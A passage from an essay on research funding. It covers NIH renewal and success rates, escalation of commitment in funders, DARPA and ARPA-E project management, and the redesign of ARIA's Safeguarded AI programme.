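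There is less reason to expect rewarding disagreement among reviewers to help novel work in particular. Novel proposals did not divide reviewers more than others in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found much the same for submissions to 49 journals. If novelty lowers everyone's scores, the funder has to change how reviewers score proposals or adjust for the penalty. Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching reviewers about what the funder wants, or giving them a measure of novelty with each proposal, though they tested neither in their experiment.

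## Renewals and the advantage of those already funded

Researchers who already have a grant can more easily answer reviewers' doubts about whether a project will work. The NIH releases money for most grants one year at a time. Jeremy Berg, a former director of the NIH institute NIGMS, writes in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* that the agency has historically approved 98 to 99 percent of these yearly instalments. As the last year approaches, the researcher has to apply for a competing renewal, which would pay for another full term, typically four or five years.

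The researcher submits the renewal application about nine months before the new money could start. It contains a plan for the next term, an account of progress and a list of papers. The same panels score new applications and renewals, using the same criteria, but for renewals they also consider what the researcher did with the last grant. An advisory council checks the panel's work, and the institute makes the decision. If the application is refused, the researcher may revise and resubmit it once, or submit the work as a new project. The old grant may run out before the second decision arrives.

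The current grant holder, or incumbent, has results from the old grant and also already has trained staff and working equipment, so reviewers can expect the work to start at once. Panel members serve for several years, so some may remember reviewing the project the first time and liking it.

### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

The success rate for R01s and equivalent grants fell from 21.6 percent in the fiscal year ending in September 2023 to 18.7 percent in 2024 and 13.0 percent in 2025, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). These figures combine new applications with renewals. The National Cancer Institute's *Number of RPG Awards* counts the two separately for all of the institute's research project grants. The following rates are calculated from those counts.

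| Year and type of application | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, new | 10,064 | 1,177 | 11.7% |
| 2024, renewal | 419 | 145 | 34.6% |
| 2025, new | 11,243 | 950 | 8.4% |
| 2025, renewal | 464 | 148 | 31.9% |

Renewals were three times as likely to succeed as new applications in 2024 and nearly four times as likely in 2025. The institute warns against comparing the two years because the NIH changed how it pays for grants, so the gap within each year is firmer evidence than the change between years. The new applications include small, nonrenewable exploratory grants, so the gap for R01s alone may differ.

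Renewals made up only 4 percent of the applications in this table. Incumbents also compete for new grants, where the gap is much smaller. NIH's (2026) report on early-stage investigators gives the share of applicants at each career stage who won at least one new R01 or equivalent.

| Career stage | 2024 | 2025 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage: no major NIH grant yet, within ten years of training | 26.1% | 18.9% | 28% |
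| Other newcomers: no major NIH grant yet, more than ten years after training | 15.8% | 10.0% | 37% |
| At risk: had a major grant, but no NIH money next year without a win | 23.9% | 16.9% | 29% |
| Established: has NIH money next year whatever happens | 27.3% | 19.6% | 28% |

The NIH deliberately favours early-stage investigators, which helps explain why they did almost as well as established ones. Older newcomers had about half the established group's chances and had the largest fall.

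Established and at-risk investigators have both held earlier grants, but only the established group still has funding. Panels discuss only the applications that their assigned reviewers score well at first. In 2025 they discussed at least one application from 69 percent of established investigators and 60 percent of those at risk. Among investigators whose applications were discussed, 28 percent of each group won a grant, and the two groups' rates were equally close in 2024. The advantage of current funding therefore appears in the first scores. It may reflect better proposals, or established investigators may submit more of them.

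### Paying for grants up front

The success rate fell partly because the NIH began paying more grants in full at the start. From June 2025 it required half of its remaining money for competing project grants to go to awards paid this way. Berg explains that a four-year grant paid up front uses money that could have started four grants on yearly payments, so three fewer projects can start that year.

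The drop in new grants is largest in the first year. Suppose an agency can make 400 yearly payments and starts 100 four-year grants each year, so 300 payments go to earlier grants. If it spends 40 of the remaining 100 on grants paid in full up front, it can start 10 of those and 60 ordinary ones, 30 percent fewer grants than before. The next year, only 260 payments go to earlier grants. If the agency again spends 40 percent of the remaining 140 on grants paid up front, it can start 98 grants in total.

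The NIH's award counts followed a similar path. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) reports that competitive awards of all kinds fell by 19 percent in 2025, then recovered in 2026 to 15,680, 2 percent below 2024. Congress had capped up-front funding for 2026 at the 2025 amount. Up-front funding covered 22 percent of competing project grants in 2026, compared with 25 percent in 2025 and 10 percent in 2024. More than half of the up-front awards in 2026 were two-year exploratory grants, which leave more money for other awards than four-year grants do. Berg had estimated that the extra up-front funding would reduce the number of awards in 2026 by about 970. The recovery does not contradict this estimate, which is relative to what the NIH could otherwise have funded that year.

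Timing determined who bore the loss. Researchers in the middle of a grant did not have to compete, and The Transmitter's *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025* (2025) reports that two neuroscience institutes made at least as many yearly continuation awards as before. Researchers whose grants ended in 2025 had to compete in a bad year while they had staff to pay. At the cancer institute, however, the number of successful renewals hardly changed, and the whole decline fell on new applicants. New applicants who won an up-front grant gained some security because they do not have to wait for yearly instalments.

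Another change may work against investigators who already have funding. The Scientist's *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a strategy announced in November 2025 that ended fixed score cutoffs and made the amount of NIH money an investigator already has a factor for institutes to consider. The strategy came too late to affect the 2025 rates.

### How renewal rates add up

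If a funder renews a share f of its grants at the end of every term, a grant lasts on average

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 / (1 − f) terms.

At a renewal rate of 40 percent, funding lasts an average of 1.7 terms, and at 80 percent, roughly HHMI's rate, it lasts five. With four-year terms, that is about seven years and twenty years. A higher renewal rate also leaves less room for newcomers. A funder that always supports 100 grants has 60 places to fill at the end of each term if the rate is 40 percent, and 20 if it is 80 percent.

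The f in this formula is the share of all expiring grants that the funder renews. It differs from the success rate of renewal applications because some holders never apply and others succeed on the second attempt. NIGMS (2015) measured f for R01s first awarded between 2004 and 2007. New investigators renewed 36 percent of their first grants, while established investigators renewed 30 percent of their new projects. Including established investigators' long-running projects raised their rate to 46 percent.

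A grant's chance of renewal therefore increased with its age. Suppose 36 percent of grants get a first renewal and assume, for illustration, that half of the remaining grants get each later one. The average grant then lasts 1 + 0.36 / 0.5, or about 1.7 terms, but a grant that gets its first renewal lasts three terms in total on average. The rising renewal rate does not prove that panels favour old projects, because weaker projects drop out early and leave a stronger group behind.

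A single round can also look very different depending on how you count it. Suppose 30 grant holders apply for renewal and 40 percent succeed, while 100 newcomers apply and 20 percent succeed. The holders submit 23 percent of the applications and win 12 of the 32 awards, or 37.5 percent. If both groups had succeeded at the same overall rate, the holders would have won seven or eight. The other four or five awards may have gone to better applications, or to people who benefited from already having a grant. Holders' applications are probably better on average, because holders have already won one competition and those whose last term went badly may not apply.

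### Applicants just above and below the line

Incumbency advantage is the part of the gap that quality does not explain. The best evidence on it comes from comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff, who should start out about equally good.

In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared recent PhDs who scored just above and just below the funding line for early-career grants from the main Dutch research funder. Over the next eight years, those just above the line obtained more than twice as much research money as those just below it, a difference of €180,000. They found no sign that the winners did better in later competitions because of what the first grant had helped them achieve; having won seemed to help in itself. But part of the gap arose because the losers applied less often for later grants, which fairer reviewing could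 not correct.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) found an apparently opposite effect in *Early-career setback and future career impact*. They compared 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed an R01 between 1990 and 2005 with 561 who narrowly won one. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by more than 10 percentage points. Among those who stayed, however, 16.1 percent of the papers that near-miss scientists published over the next five years were among the most cited 5 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for the narrow winners.

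A rough calculation suggests that the departure of weaker researchers does not fully explain the near misses' advantage. Suppose an extra 10 percent of the near misses left, and that they would have published as many papers as the others but no highly cited ones. Had they stayed, the group's share of highly cited papers would have been 0.9 × 16.1 = 14.5 percent, still above the winners' 13.3. Wang, Jones and Wang made a similar check by removing weak performers from the winning group, and the near misses stayed ahead. They conclude that the setback itself probably improved the work of those who persevered, though their data cannot show how.

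In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied R01 applications from 1980 to 2000, using the jump in the chance of funding at the cutoff to estimate how a grant affected its holder's output. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra paper over five years, an increase of 7 percent. They attribute this small effect to rejected applicants finding other money. Such grants may still have mattered a great deal to science, since without any of them there might have been no other money to find.

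These studies measure different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. The Dutch study counts later funding and includes people who stopped applying. The 2019 study's comparison of papers leaves out those who disappeared, so it provides little evidence about whether losing was good for the average applicant. Jacob and Lefgren's sample covers R01 applicants in general, many of them with established laboratories and other sources of money, while the other two studies follow people near the start of their careers. A narrow win can therefore bring a young researcher more money later and a better chance of staying in science without improving the resulting papers.

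If that is right, funders reward earlier funding more than its effect on research justifies, and part of the incumbents' lead comes from having been funded before. How large that part is for renewals is still unknown. The Dutch and 2019 studies start with people seeking an early grant, and neither shows how a ten-year-old project would have fared if its holder had applied as a newcomer.

In NIGMS's records, new investigators whose first applications scored at the 20th percentile or worse later renewed their grants about as often as, or more often than, those who scored in the top tenth. The first scores may have been poor guides to quality, as studies of peer review suggest, or a few years of funding may have given the borderline winners the results and staff that make a renewal application persuasive. Either way, many of the applicants ranked just below the borderline winners could probably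 have renewed grants too if they had been funded.

### When the money stops for a while

A staffed laboratory helps a researcher win a renewal, but its costs continue if the renewal is late. In *Science, interrupted* (2023), Tham found that laboratories cut spending when an R01 renewal was delayed, and that those with other grants were better protected.

In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) followed the people who worked in these laboratories. They linked university payroll records to American tax and census data and compared staff whose funding lapsed for more than 30 days, before and after the lapse, with staff whose funding was continuous. In laboratories that depended on a single R01, an interruption made staff 3 percentage points, or 40 percent, more likely not to be working in the United States. About half of those people appeared to have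 left the country permanently, and they became 90 percent less likely to publish in a given year. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20 percent less than staff whose funding was continuous.

The NIH eventually renewed these grants, but the laboratories had already lost people from projects that reviewers had judged worth continuing. Even with a renewed grant, a laboratory cannot easily replace someone who knew how to run the experiment. HHMI avoids such a sudden stop even for investigators it does not renew, by phasing down their funding over two years.

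Since 2025 even the yearly instalments of NIH grants have become less reliable. WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved* (2026) reports that 3.9 percent arrived at least 90 days late in fiscal 2025 and 2.7 percent in 2026, compared with 0.7 percent from 2021 to 2024. When a payment to Ryan Gutenkunst, who heads a biology department at the University of Arizona, was late, he began planning whom he would have to dismiss. His university lent him money until the payment came two and a half months later. He said that such loans have a 90-day window and that universities have become more hesitant to offer them.

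A researcher who fears a gap in funding has good reason to seek a second grant early. A second grant protects the laboratory and could pay for a new line of work. But the easiest one to win is often for a project close to the first, and a laboratory with one grant has little to spare for anything else.

### Slow work and stale work

Renewal also directly affects which topics researchers choose. They can apply for a renewal if they continue the same project, but have to submit a new application to work on something unrelated. At the cancer institute's 2025 rates, a renewal has a 32 percent chance of being funded and a new application about 8 percent. The gap is probably smaller for incumbents, since an experienced scientist's new proposal should do better than average. Incumbents can also apply for both, and many of the established investigators who win new R01s presumably add a project while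 keeping the old one. Still, anyone with time to write only one application has a strong reason to continue the same project.

This persistence can be valuable. If each grant term lasts four years, an idea that needs twelve years of work has to survive two renewals. Its chance of surviving both is 16 percent (0.4²) at a renewal rate of 40 percent, and 64 percent at a rate of 80 percent. But a funder that raises its renewal rate for everyone also gives the same protection to projects that ran out of interesting questions after their first term.

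The criteria panels use at renewal determine whether they better protect stale projects or slow ones. A panel that counts papers would favour the stale project, because experienced staff can produce a steady series of papers, each a small variation on the last, while a slow project may have only a working method and some failed experiments to report. Capecchi's laboratory would have looked unproductive if his renewal had come up a year or two before he had strong evidence for gene targeting. Panels are more likely to tell the two apart if they ask what the researchers learned during the last grant term about whether their idea will work, but they will sometimes have to renew a grant before the answer is clear.

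## Why funders keep backing failing projects

When a grant without clear results comes up for renewal, someone at the funder has to decide whether to keep paying for the project. That person may renew the grant because the project could still succeed. They may also renew it because they approved the project and don't want to have been wrong, or because they expect criticism for stopping. An outsider can't tell from the renewal alone which of these motives led to it.

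### What the next payment buys

A decision to continue should depend on the return on future spending, as Northcraft (1986) puts it, because the money already spent is gone either way. Let c be the cost of the next stage, q the chance that it succeeds, F the cost of finishing the project after a success, and V the value of the finished project. If the funder will stop after a failure, the next stage is worth paying for when

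q × (V − F) > c.

Suppose a funder has spent $8 million on a project. Another test would cost $1 million and has a 25 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, the funder could spend another $2 million to finish the project and produce something worth $10 million. Paying for the test, and finishing only if it succeeds, gains $1 million on average (0.25 × (10 − 2) − 1), so the funder should go ahead. Even if the test succeeds, the project will lose $1 million overall, because the funder will have spent $11 million, but stopping now would lose $8 million.

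Suppose the test fails. The team has a plausible explanation and proposes another $1 million test, this time with a 10 percent chance of success. That test would lose $0.2 million on average (0.1 × 8 − 1), so the funder should stop, even though it has already spent $9 million and the new test costs no more than the last one. The break-even chance is 12.5 percent, so a programme officer who puts the odds at 15 percent would continue, and would be hard to prove wrong. The decision depends on a probability estimate that often comes from people who want the project to work.

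The formula leaves out two things. A funder with a fixed budget should also compare the expected gain from continuing a project with what the same money would achieve in the best proposal it would have to reject. And a funder that promised researchers it would tolerate early failure may have to keep paying so that future applicants believe the promise.

### Being answerable for the first choice

The best-known evidence that people continue for worse reasons comes from *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976). Staw had 240 business students play an executive at a company with falling profits. About half chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get an extra $10 million for research and development. The others learned that somebody else had already chosen. All of them then saw the next five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered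 or kept losing money and the other had done the opposite. They then split another $20 million between the two divisions.

Among the 119 students who had made the first choice, those whose division had done badly gave it 64.8 percent of the new money, or about $13 million, compared with 46.0 percent, or about $9 million, from those whose division had done well. The difference was smaller among students who had not made the first choice. Researchers call this tendency to put more money into one's own failing choice escalation of commitment. *Vicarious Entrapment* gives the usual explanation, which is that bad news threatens people's good opinion of themselves, so they put in more money hoping to prove they were right.

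In *Escalation Bias* (1993), Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek object that Staw's students could not have known the right answer. The case gave past sales and earnings but not the expected return on new spending, so a student could defend putting the money into either division. Research also takes time, and a student who backed the losing division may have thought five years was too short to judge it. The experiment shows that responsibility changed what the students did, but not that the change was a mistake.

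Armstrong and colleagues also failed to reproduce the effect. They got the case materials from Staw, changed the investment to advertising or product design, and ran seven comparisons with 365 students, all of whom had made the original investment choice themselves. Averaged over the seven comparisons, students put 54.1 percent of the new money into their original choice after bad results and 55.2 percent after good ones. The different type of investment doesn't fully explain this, because Singer and Singer, whom they cite, kept the research and development setting and their 96 participants gave a failing project 46 percent, compared with 64.8 percent in Staw's experiment.

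Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Economics and Business Review*, repeated Staw's original case in Polish with 365 people. Participants gave more money to successful projects than to failing ones, and it made no measurable difference whether they had made the first choice themselves. Staw had asked participants to justify that choice in writing, which might have made them feel more answerable for it, and Białek and colleagues did not. But Armstrong and colleagues did ask for an explanation and still found no escalation.

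Other recent attempts are more favourable to Staw. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used standard methods from experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had made the original investment. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports partial support for Staw's findings.

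*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined more than 35 years of research to compare explanations for escalation, and found that personal responsibility was among the factors associated with more of it. However, several of the failed and mixed replications came later, and an average of published studies is too high if journals printed mostly the successes. Responsibility probably makes some people persist, but the gap of almost 19 percentage points in Staw's experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The participants were also mostly students dividing imaginary money. A programme officer's need to defend their reputation could make the effect stronger, while having colleagues and other uses for the money could make it weaker.

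### How persistence looks to others

Observers seem to reward people who persist. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision-makers who added to an earlier investment as more competent, warmer and more confident than those who stopped. When there had been no earlier investment, the ratings reversed. The pattern also held when real money was at stake. An officer who ends a grant may therefore save the funder money but still lose standing. Similarly, Armstrong and colleagues argue that managers may sensibly keep a project alive to avoid a bad mark on their records, even when this is bad for the company.

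Honest optimism can have the same result. Describing a later review he wrote with three colleagues, Sleesman reports that positivity encouraged escalation in settings that included government agencies funding weak programmes and climbers facing bad weather on Everest. One study in the review followed an English hospital that continued unsafe practices for more than a decade. In the example above, a little optimism would be enough to raise the estimated odds from 10 percent to more than 12.5 percent.

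### Patient investors and late ones

Venture capitalists have their money at stake and invest it in rounds so that they can stop funding a failing company. But *Throwing Good Money after Bad?* (Guler, 2007) found that venture firms became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds, even as the expected returns declined. Guler attributes this partly to politics inside the firms and to their relations with co-investors.

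Tian and Wang found that companies with failure-tolerant investors are more innovative, which seems to conflict with Guler's findings. But they measured tolerance by how long an investor had kept funding companies that eventually failed, so late stopping in Guler's study would count as tolerance in theirs. They measured innovation by the patents of companies that had gone public, which leaves out most of the money that patient investors lost.

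Both findings can be true because the value of waiting falls with each round. Suppose an investor gives ten struggling companies another $2 million each, and two recover and become worth $15 million apiece. That round costs $20 million and returns $30 million. If the investor then gives the remaining eight the same amount and one recovers, the second round costs $16 million and returns $15 million. The investor is $9 million ahead overall, and the three survivors would probably credit its patience, but it should have stopped after the first round. Tian and Wang's result supports some patience, and Guler's suggests that investors often keep funding companies for too long.

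### The opposite mistake

Funders can also be too reluctant to take risks in the first place. *The Risk of Caution* (Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2020) asked 191 master's students in business and finance to act as the head of a company's research division. The students saw projects that seven reviewers had scored from 1 to 5. A computer then drew each project's result at random from a distribution with the same mean and variance as its scores, so a project that divided reviewers was more likely to turn out very good or very bad.

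The top quarter of students won $25 and the top tenth $100, with no penalty for a low score. So between two projects with the same average score, the one with more disagreement gave a better chance of a prize. Students still chose the one with less disagreement 75 percent of the time.

Carson and colleagues use two projects to illustrate what can be lost by avoiding those that reviewers disagree about. Both projects have an average score of 4. All seven reviewers give the first a 4, while the second gets three 3s, one 4 and three 5s. If a 5 means a possible breakthrough and each reviewer's score is equally likely to be right, the first has no chance of a breakthrough and the second has a 43 percent chance. Their estimates imply that the students would be 16 percentage points less likely to choose the second.

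The students became more cautious when they saw how much each project's scores varied, and most were then willing to accept a lower average score to avoid disagreement. When they built a portfolio within a budget, those with smaller budgets avoided disagreement most. Students who liked risk in separate gambles chose bolder projects and scored better, which suggests that which staff a funder chooses matters as well as how it rewards them.

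The students may have taken disagreement as a sign of a bad project, regardless of the instructions. In a later experiment by the same research group, biomedical scientists who had held NIH grants slightly preferred projects that divided reviewers. Familiarity with research might explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different payments and numbers of reviewers.

A funder can easily reject an uncertain newcomer and then renew a disappointing project because its staff know that project well. Correcting one of these mistakes could worsen the other. For example, an officer blamed by the funder for keeping a failure going may next abandon a slow project that would have worked. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting with a failure and abandoning a promising project too early had different effects on how far managers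 escalated their commitment to the next project.

### A foundation that published its own failure

Few funders publish accounts of projects that went badly. The James Irvine Foundation, a private foundation in California, published one in 2007, titled *Midcourse Corrections to a Major Initiative*. It describes CORAL, a $60 million after-school programme in five Californian cities that was meant to raise the achievement of children at struggling schools. Partway through, a review found that the programme cost too much and taught too little. The foundation then rebuilt it around reading and writing.

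Several circumstances made this easier to publish. The foundation is funded by an endowment, so it had no donors or voters who might withdraw their money. Its president took office after the programme began and was less exposed to blame for the original design. The foundation could also describe a recovery, which makes failure much less awkward to admit. These circumstances also make CORAL a poor guide to how often funders fail, because a funder that never repaired its failure has less reason to publish.

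CORAL also shows that admitting failure and stopping are separate decisions, since the foundation admitted that its first design had failed and then funded a second. Whether that was sensible depends on how much the rebuilt programme was likely to achieve with the remaining money compared with other after-school programmes, which can't be judged from an honest account of the first half.

### Stages, written criteria and new decision-makers

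Paying in stages gives a funder chances to stop, but the venture firms Guler studied became less willing to take them. Staging may work better if each renewal has to compete against new proposals. In an experiment with 100 business students, McCain (1986) found that having other investments available limited escalation. Participants also cut back after initially escalating, so some funders may stop without any special rule, though later than they should.

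A funder can also write down beforehand which results would lead it to stop. This prevents staff from lowering the standard once they know the results, but they have to choose the standard carefully. Suppose a project has a 25 percent chance of working, and the funder should continue only if that chance is at least 12.5 percent. The funder sets a milestone that 80 percent of good projects would reach and 20 percent of bad ones. If the project misses it, the chance that it is good falls to

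(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8) = 7.7%,

and the funder should stop. A harder milestone, which only 40 percent of good projects and 10 percent of bad ones would reach, leaves the chance at 18 percent after a miss, and the funder should continue. Ambitious milestones can therefore be bad stopping criteria. For slow work, the funder would do better to choose an intermediate result that a sound project should almost always produce, such as a working method.

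Direct evidence on written criteria is thin. Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that people persisted less when they had set minimum targets in advance, when bad results threatened them less, and when others would judge how they made the decision rather than its outcome. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this work, a 2021 study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues that followed the original materials as closely as possible and did not reproduce the effects. That study concerned how people are held to account, so it provides little evidence about minimum targets.

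There is better evidence for having somebody else decide on renewal, including from outside the laboratory. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found less escalation in commercial lending when a bank monitored its lenders more closely or transferred a borrower to a different lender. But some lenders avoided this intervention by not downgrading a borrower's risk rating, and then increased their commitment to that borrower. Research funders run the same risk if a bad progress report automatically triggers a review, since the officer who writes the report may want to avoid the review. An outside expert could write the report instead.

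*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) found that assigning first and later decisions to different people in a working organization reduced escalation only under some conditions. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) suggests why. In its two experiments, people who had made the first choice persisted because they liked the option they had chosen. Newcomers who preferred the same option reinvested about as much, and responsibility for the first choice had no further effect. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* reports that a later replication of work on changing the decision-maker had mixed results.

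If officers renew failing projects more because they like them than because they feel responsible for having chosen them, a funder gains little by passing the renewal decision to a colleague who shares the first officer's enthusiasm for the field. It needs someone who would have been willing to reject the project at the start. That person will usually know less about the work and may mistake a slow project for a failing one. The original officer can still supply the evidence and argue for renewal, as long as someone else decides.

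## Fixed-term programme managers, from DARPA to ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Some agencies regularly replace the people who decide whether projects continue. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the US Department of Defense founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, hires scientists and engineers as programme managers for a few years at a time. Each manager designs a programme, chooses who works on it, and can redirect or end its projects. By 2018 DARPA had about 100 managers and $3 billion a year for outside research. The Department of Energy's ARPA-E, first funded in 2009, works in much the same way on about a tenth of the budget. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also has fixed-term directors run its programmes. In 2025 one of these directors cancelled an £18 million award in AI safety shortly before applications closed.

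### How a programme runs

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how these managers usually work. A new manager comes from a university, a company or another part of government and stays three to five years. At ARPA-E the term is three years, and the manager may spend half of it designing a programme. The manager finds a problem other funders have neglected, discusses it with researchers and companies, and persuades the agency's leaders that a targeted investment could make a difference. A typical programme might offer ten teams $3 million each to reach a measurable target. For example, ARPA-E's 2010 battery programme accepted only projects that expected to store electricity for $100 per kilowatt-hour, a cost low enough to transform the industry.

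The manager then chooses the teams. DARPA managers can do this without outside reviewers. ARPA-E managers consult reviewers but often depart from their scores. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a 2017 review by the National Academies, which advise the US government, reports that about half of ARPA-E's projects would not have been funded if the agency had chosen the proposals with the highest average scores. Managers often fund several competing approaches, so the programme can continue if one fails.

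Each team agrees milestones with the manager and reports on them every quarter. The manager can then change the milestones, budget or timetable. The National Academies note that the law governing ARPA-E also requires managers to recommend ending projects that fall short. The agency's director makes the final decision.

Under Manso's theory, a threat of early termination should make researchers choose safe work. Azoulay and colleagues answer that in these agencies the manager does most of the exploring, by choosing a risky goal and the teams to pursue it. Close monitoring should also help, because a manager who reviews a team's data every quarter can see what the team tried as well as whether it succeeded. Researchers can still protect themselves by agreeing to easy milestones, but ARPA-E managers may make later milestones harder if a team meets the early ones too easily.

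Unlike an HHMI investigator, a DARPA team that finds something unexpected has to convince its manager that the discovery serves the programme before pursuing it.

Azoulay and colleagues think the model works best for a technology that exists but is still little developed, in an industry where good inventions struggle to reach the market. The programme also needs a goal that managers can measure progress towards. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the model would suit the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, because nobody can measure how close scientists are to understanding the brain. Without such a measure, a manager would have little basis for deciding which projects to stop.

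It is uncertain whether the model produces more breakthroughs than other kinds of funding. The internet and GPS, which DARPA's supporters cite as successes, don't show how many of its projects failed. Azoulay and colleagues know of only two academic researchers who have had access to DARPA's internal archives. ARPA-E's awards led to more patents than similar awards from other parts of the Department of Energy, and to at least as many papers. The difference could be due to its managers or to the subjects it chose. DARPA has also changed its methods. In the 1960s and 1990s it issued broad calls and funded promising people, while directors in the mid-1970s and the 2000s emphasized milestones that a project had to meet to continue.

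### How often ARPA-E managers stop projects

The best data come from ARPA-E, which gave its project records to the National Academies for a review. Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney worked on that review as committee members or consultants, so the main studies of the agency are not independent of one another.

ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6 percent, according to the National Academies. The same chapter counts only 234 projects completed by the end of 2015. If all 25 were among those, the rate would be 11 percent. Even 11 percent is low for an agency known for stopping failing projects. At the NIH's usual approval rate for yearly instalments, a four-year grant has a 3 to 6 percent chance of losing one of its last three. The reasons may differ, but the two agencies seem to stop projects at more similar rates than their rules suggest.

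Managers more often gave projects extra time or money. The average award was $2.3 million, and over the life of a project its budget grew by an average of $0.2 million and its length by half a year. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. Changing milestones lets a manager drop a target that has become pointless, but it also lets the manager pass a struggling project by lowering the standard.

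Each quarter the managers rated projects green if they were on track, yellow if they had missed milestones but could recover, and red if they had missed critical milestones and might not recover. The table shows how the ratings changed from one quarter to the next.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
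| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of red projects therefore improved by the next quarter, though the table excludes projects that managers ended while they were red. Thirty-nine percent of projects were red at least once, and ARPA-E ended between about one in seven and one in four of those projects early, depending on which project count is right. It had no rule that a project must end after a set number of red quarters, and some projects recovered after several in a row.

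Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used ARPA-E's internal data to study what led managers to change projects. Managers made changes often, especially to timetables, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good performance, which suggests that they used their powers mainly to limit losses. Projects that missed major milestones were also far more likely to end early. But the same managers rated the projects and recommended which to end, so this pattern shows that they acted on their own judgments, which could have been wrong. A manager who wanted to keep a failing project could also have rated it more favourably than it deserved.

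Projects were less likely to produce early results if managers had cut their time or budget than uncut projects that ended up about the same size. Managers may have correctly picked out the weak projects, or the cuts may have disrupted work that was going well. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make research funding more productive if the funder also accepts high risk at the start. An agency could test managers' judgement directly by randomly sparing some of the projects they wanted to cut and seeing how many recovered.

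### Safeguarded AI as first designed

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million and put in charge David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad". Dalrymple had spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee that AI systems behave safely. Under his plan, a powerful AI system would remain in a secure facility and produce narrower systems for tasks such as running part of a power grid. Each narrower system would come with a mathematical model of its surroundings, a specification of what it must not do, and a proof that the system met the specification. A specification might limit how much the system could raise the risk of a blackout compared with doing nothing. A small, trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it.

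The programme had three parts, which ARIA called technical areas. The first would build the mathematical language and software for writing models and checking proofs. The second would develop AI able to use those tools, and the third would apply the results to fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

ARIA planned to give all of the second area to one new or affiliated non-profit organization in Britain, for £18 million, or 31 percent of the programme's budget. DARPA usually funds several competing teams, but ARIA had candidates compete before the award, and funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

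The non-profit was also important to the rest of the programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for proposals for this award, scheduled the non-profit to approve the requirements for the new software in May 2026 and take over its maintenance in August or September 2027. ARIA also wanted the non-profit to set high standards of governance and security, because the AI it developed could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

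### The cancelled award

ARIA opened the call on 25 June 2025 and gave applicants 14 weeks, until 1 October, to write 30 to 50 pages answering five technical and nine organizational questions. They also had to find at least £3.6 million in conditional pledges from other funders and explain how they would recruit staff, ideally with evidence that particular people had agreed to join. Anyone could apply, including teams that had not received ARIA funding to prepare a proposal.

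ARIA abandoned the selection close to the deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained that the leading AI models of the previous year had all been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund.

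Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that they could stop so late. He agreed quickly, and ARIA's chief executive approved the decision on a call. A manager who has the power to stop may still need a colleague to suggest it.

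ARIA later also cancelled the planned second round of applications work. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, existing first-phase projects would run to their scheduled end, and a few exceptional teams might receive extensions. The teams building the mathematical tools kept their contracts, funding and objectives. Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, then replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

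### What changed in the new thesis

Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the new programme thesis of May 2026, that ARIA redesigned the programme because AI had advanced faster than expected and because a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only with mathematical safety checks had become less likely. ARIA therefore moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools and refocused the applications work on resilience, starting with cybersecurity.

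| | 2024 plan | May 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that AI can work under mathematical guarantees, and build support for requiring them | Use AI to build software and infrastructure that can withstand attacks and errors |
| Mathematical tools | Mainly for systems that control physical equipment | More money, and a wider scope that includes software and computer hardware |
| AI development | £18 million for one non-profit | No separate award; use AI developed elsewhere |
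| Applications | Energy, clinical trials, telecommunications and similar fields | Cybersecurity first, other fields as the tools improve |
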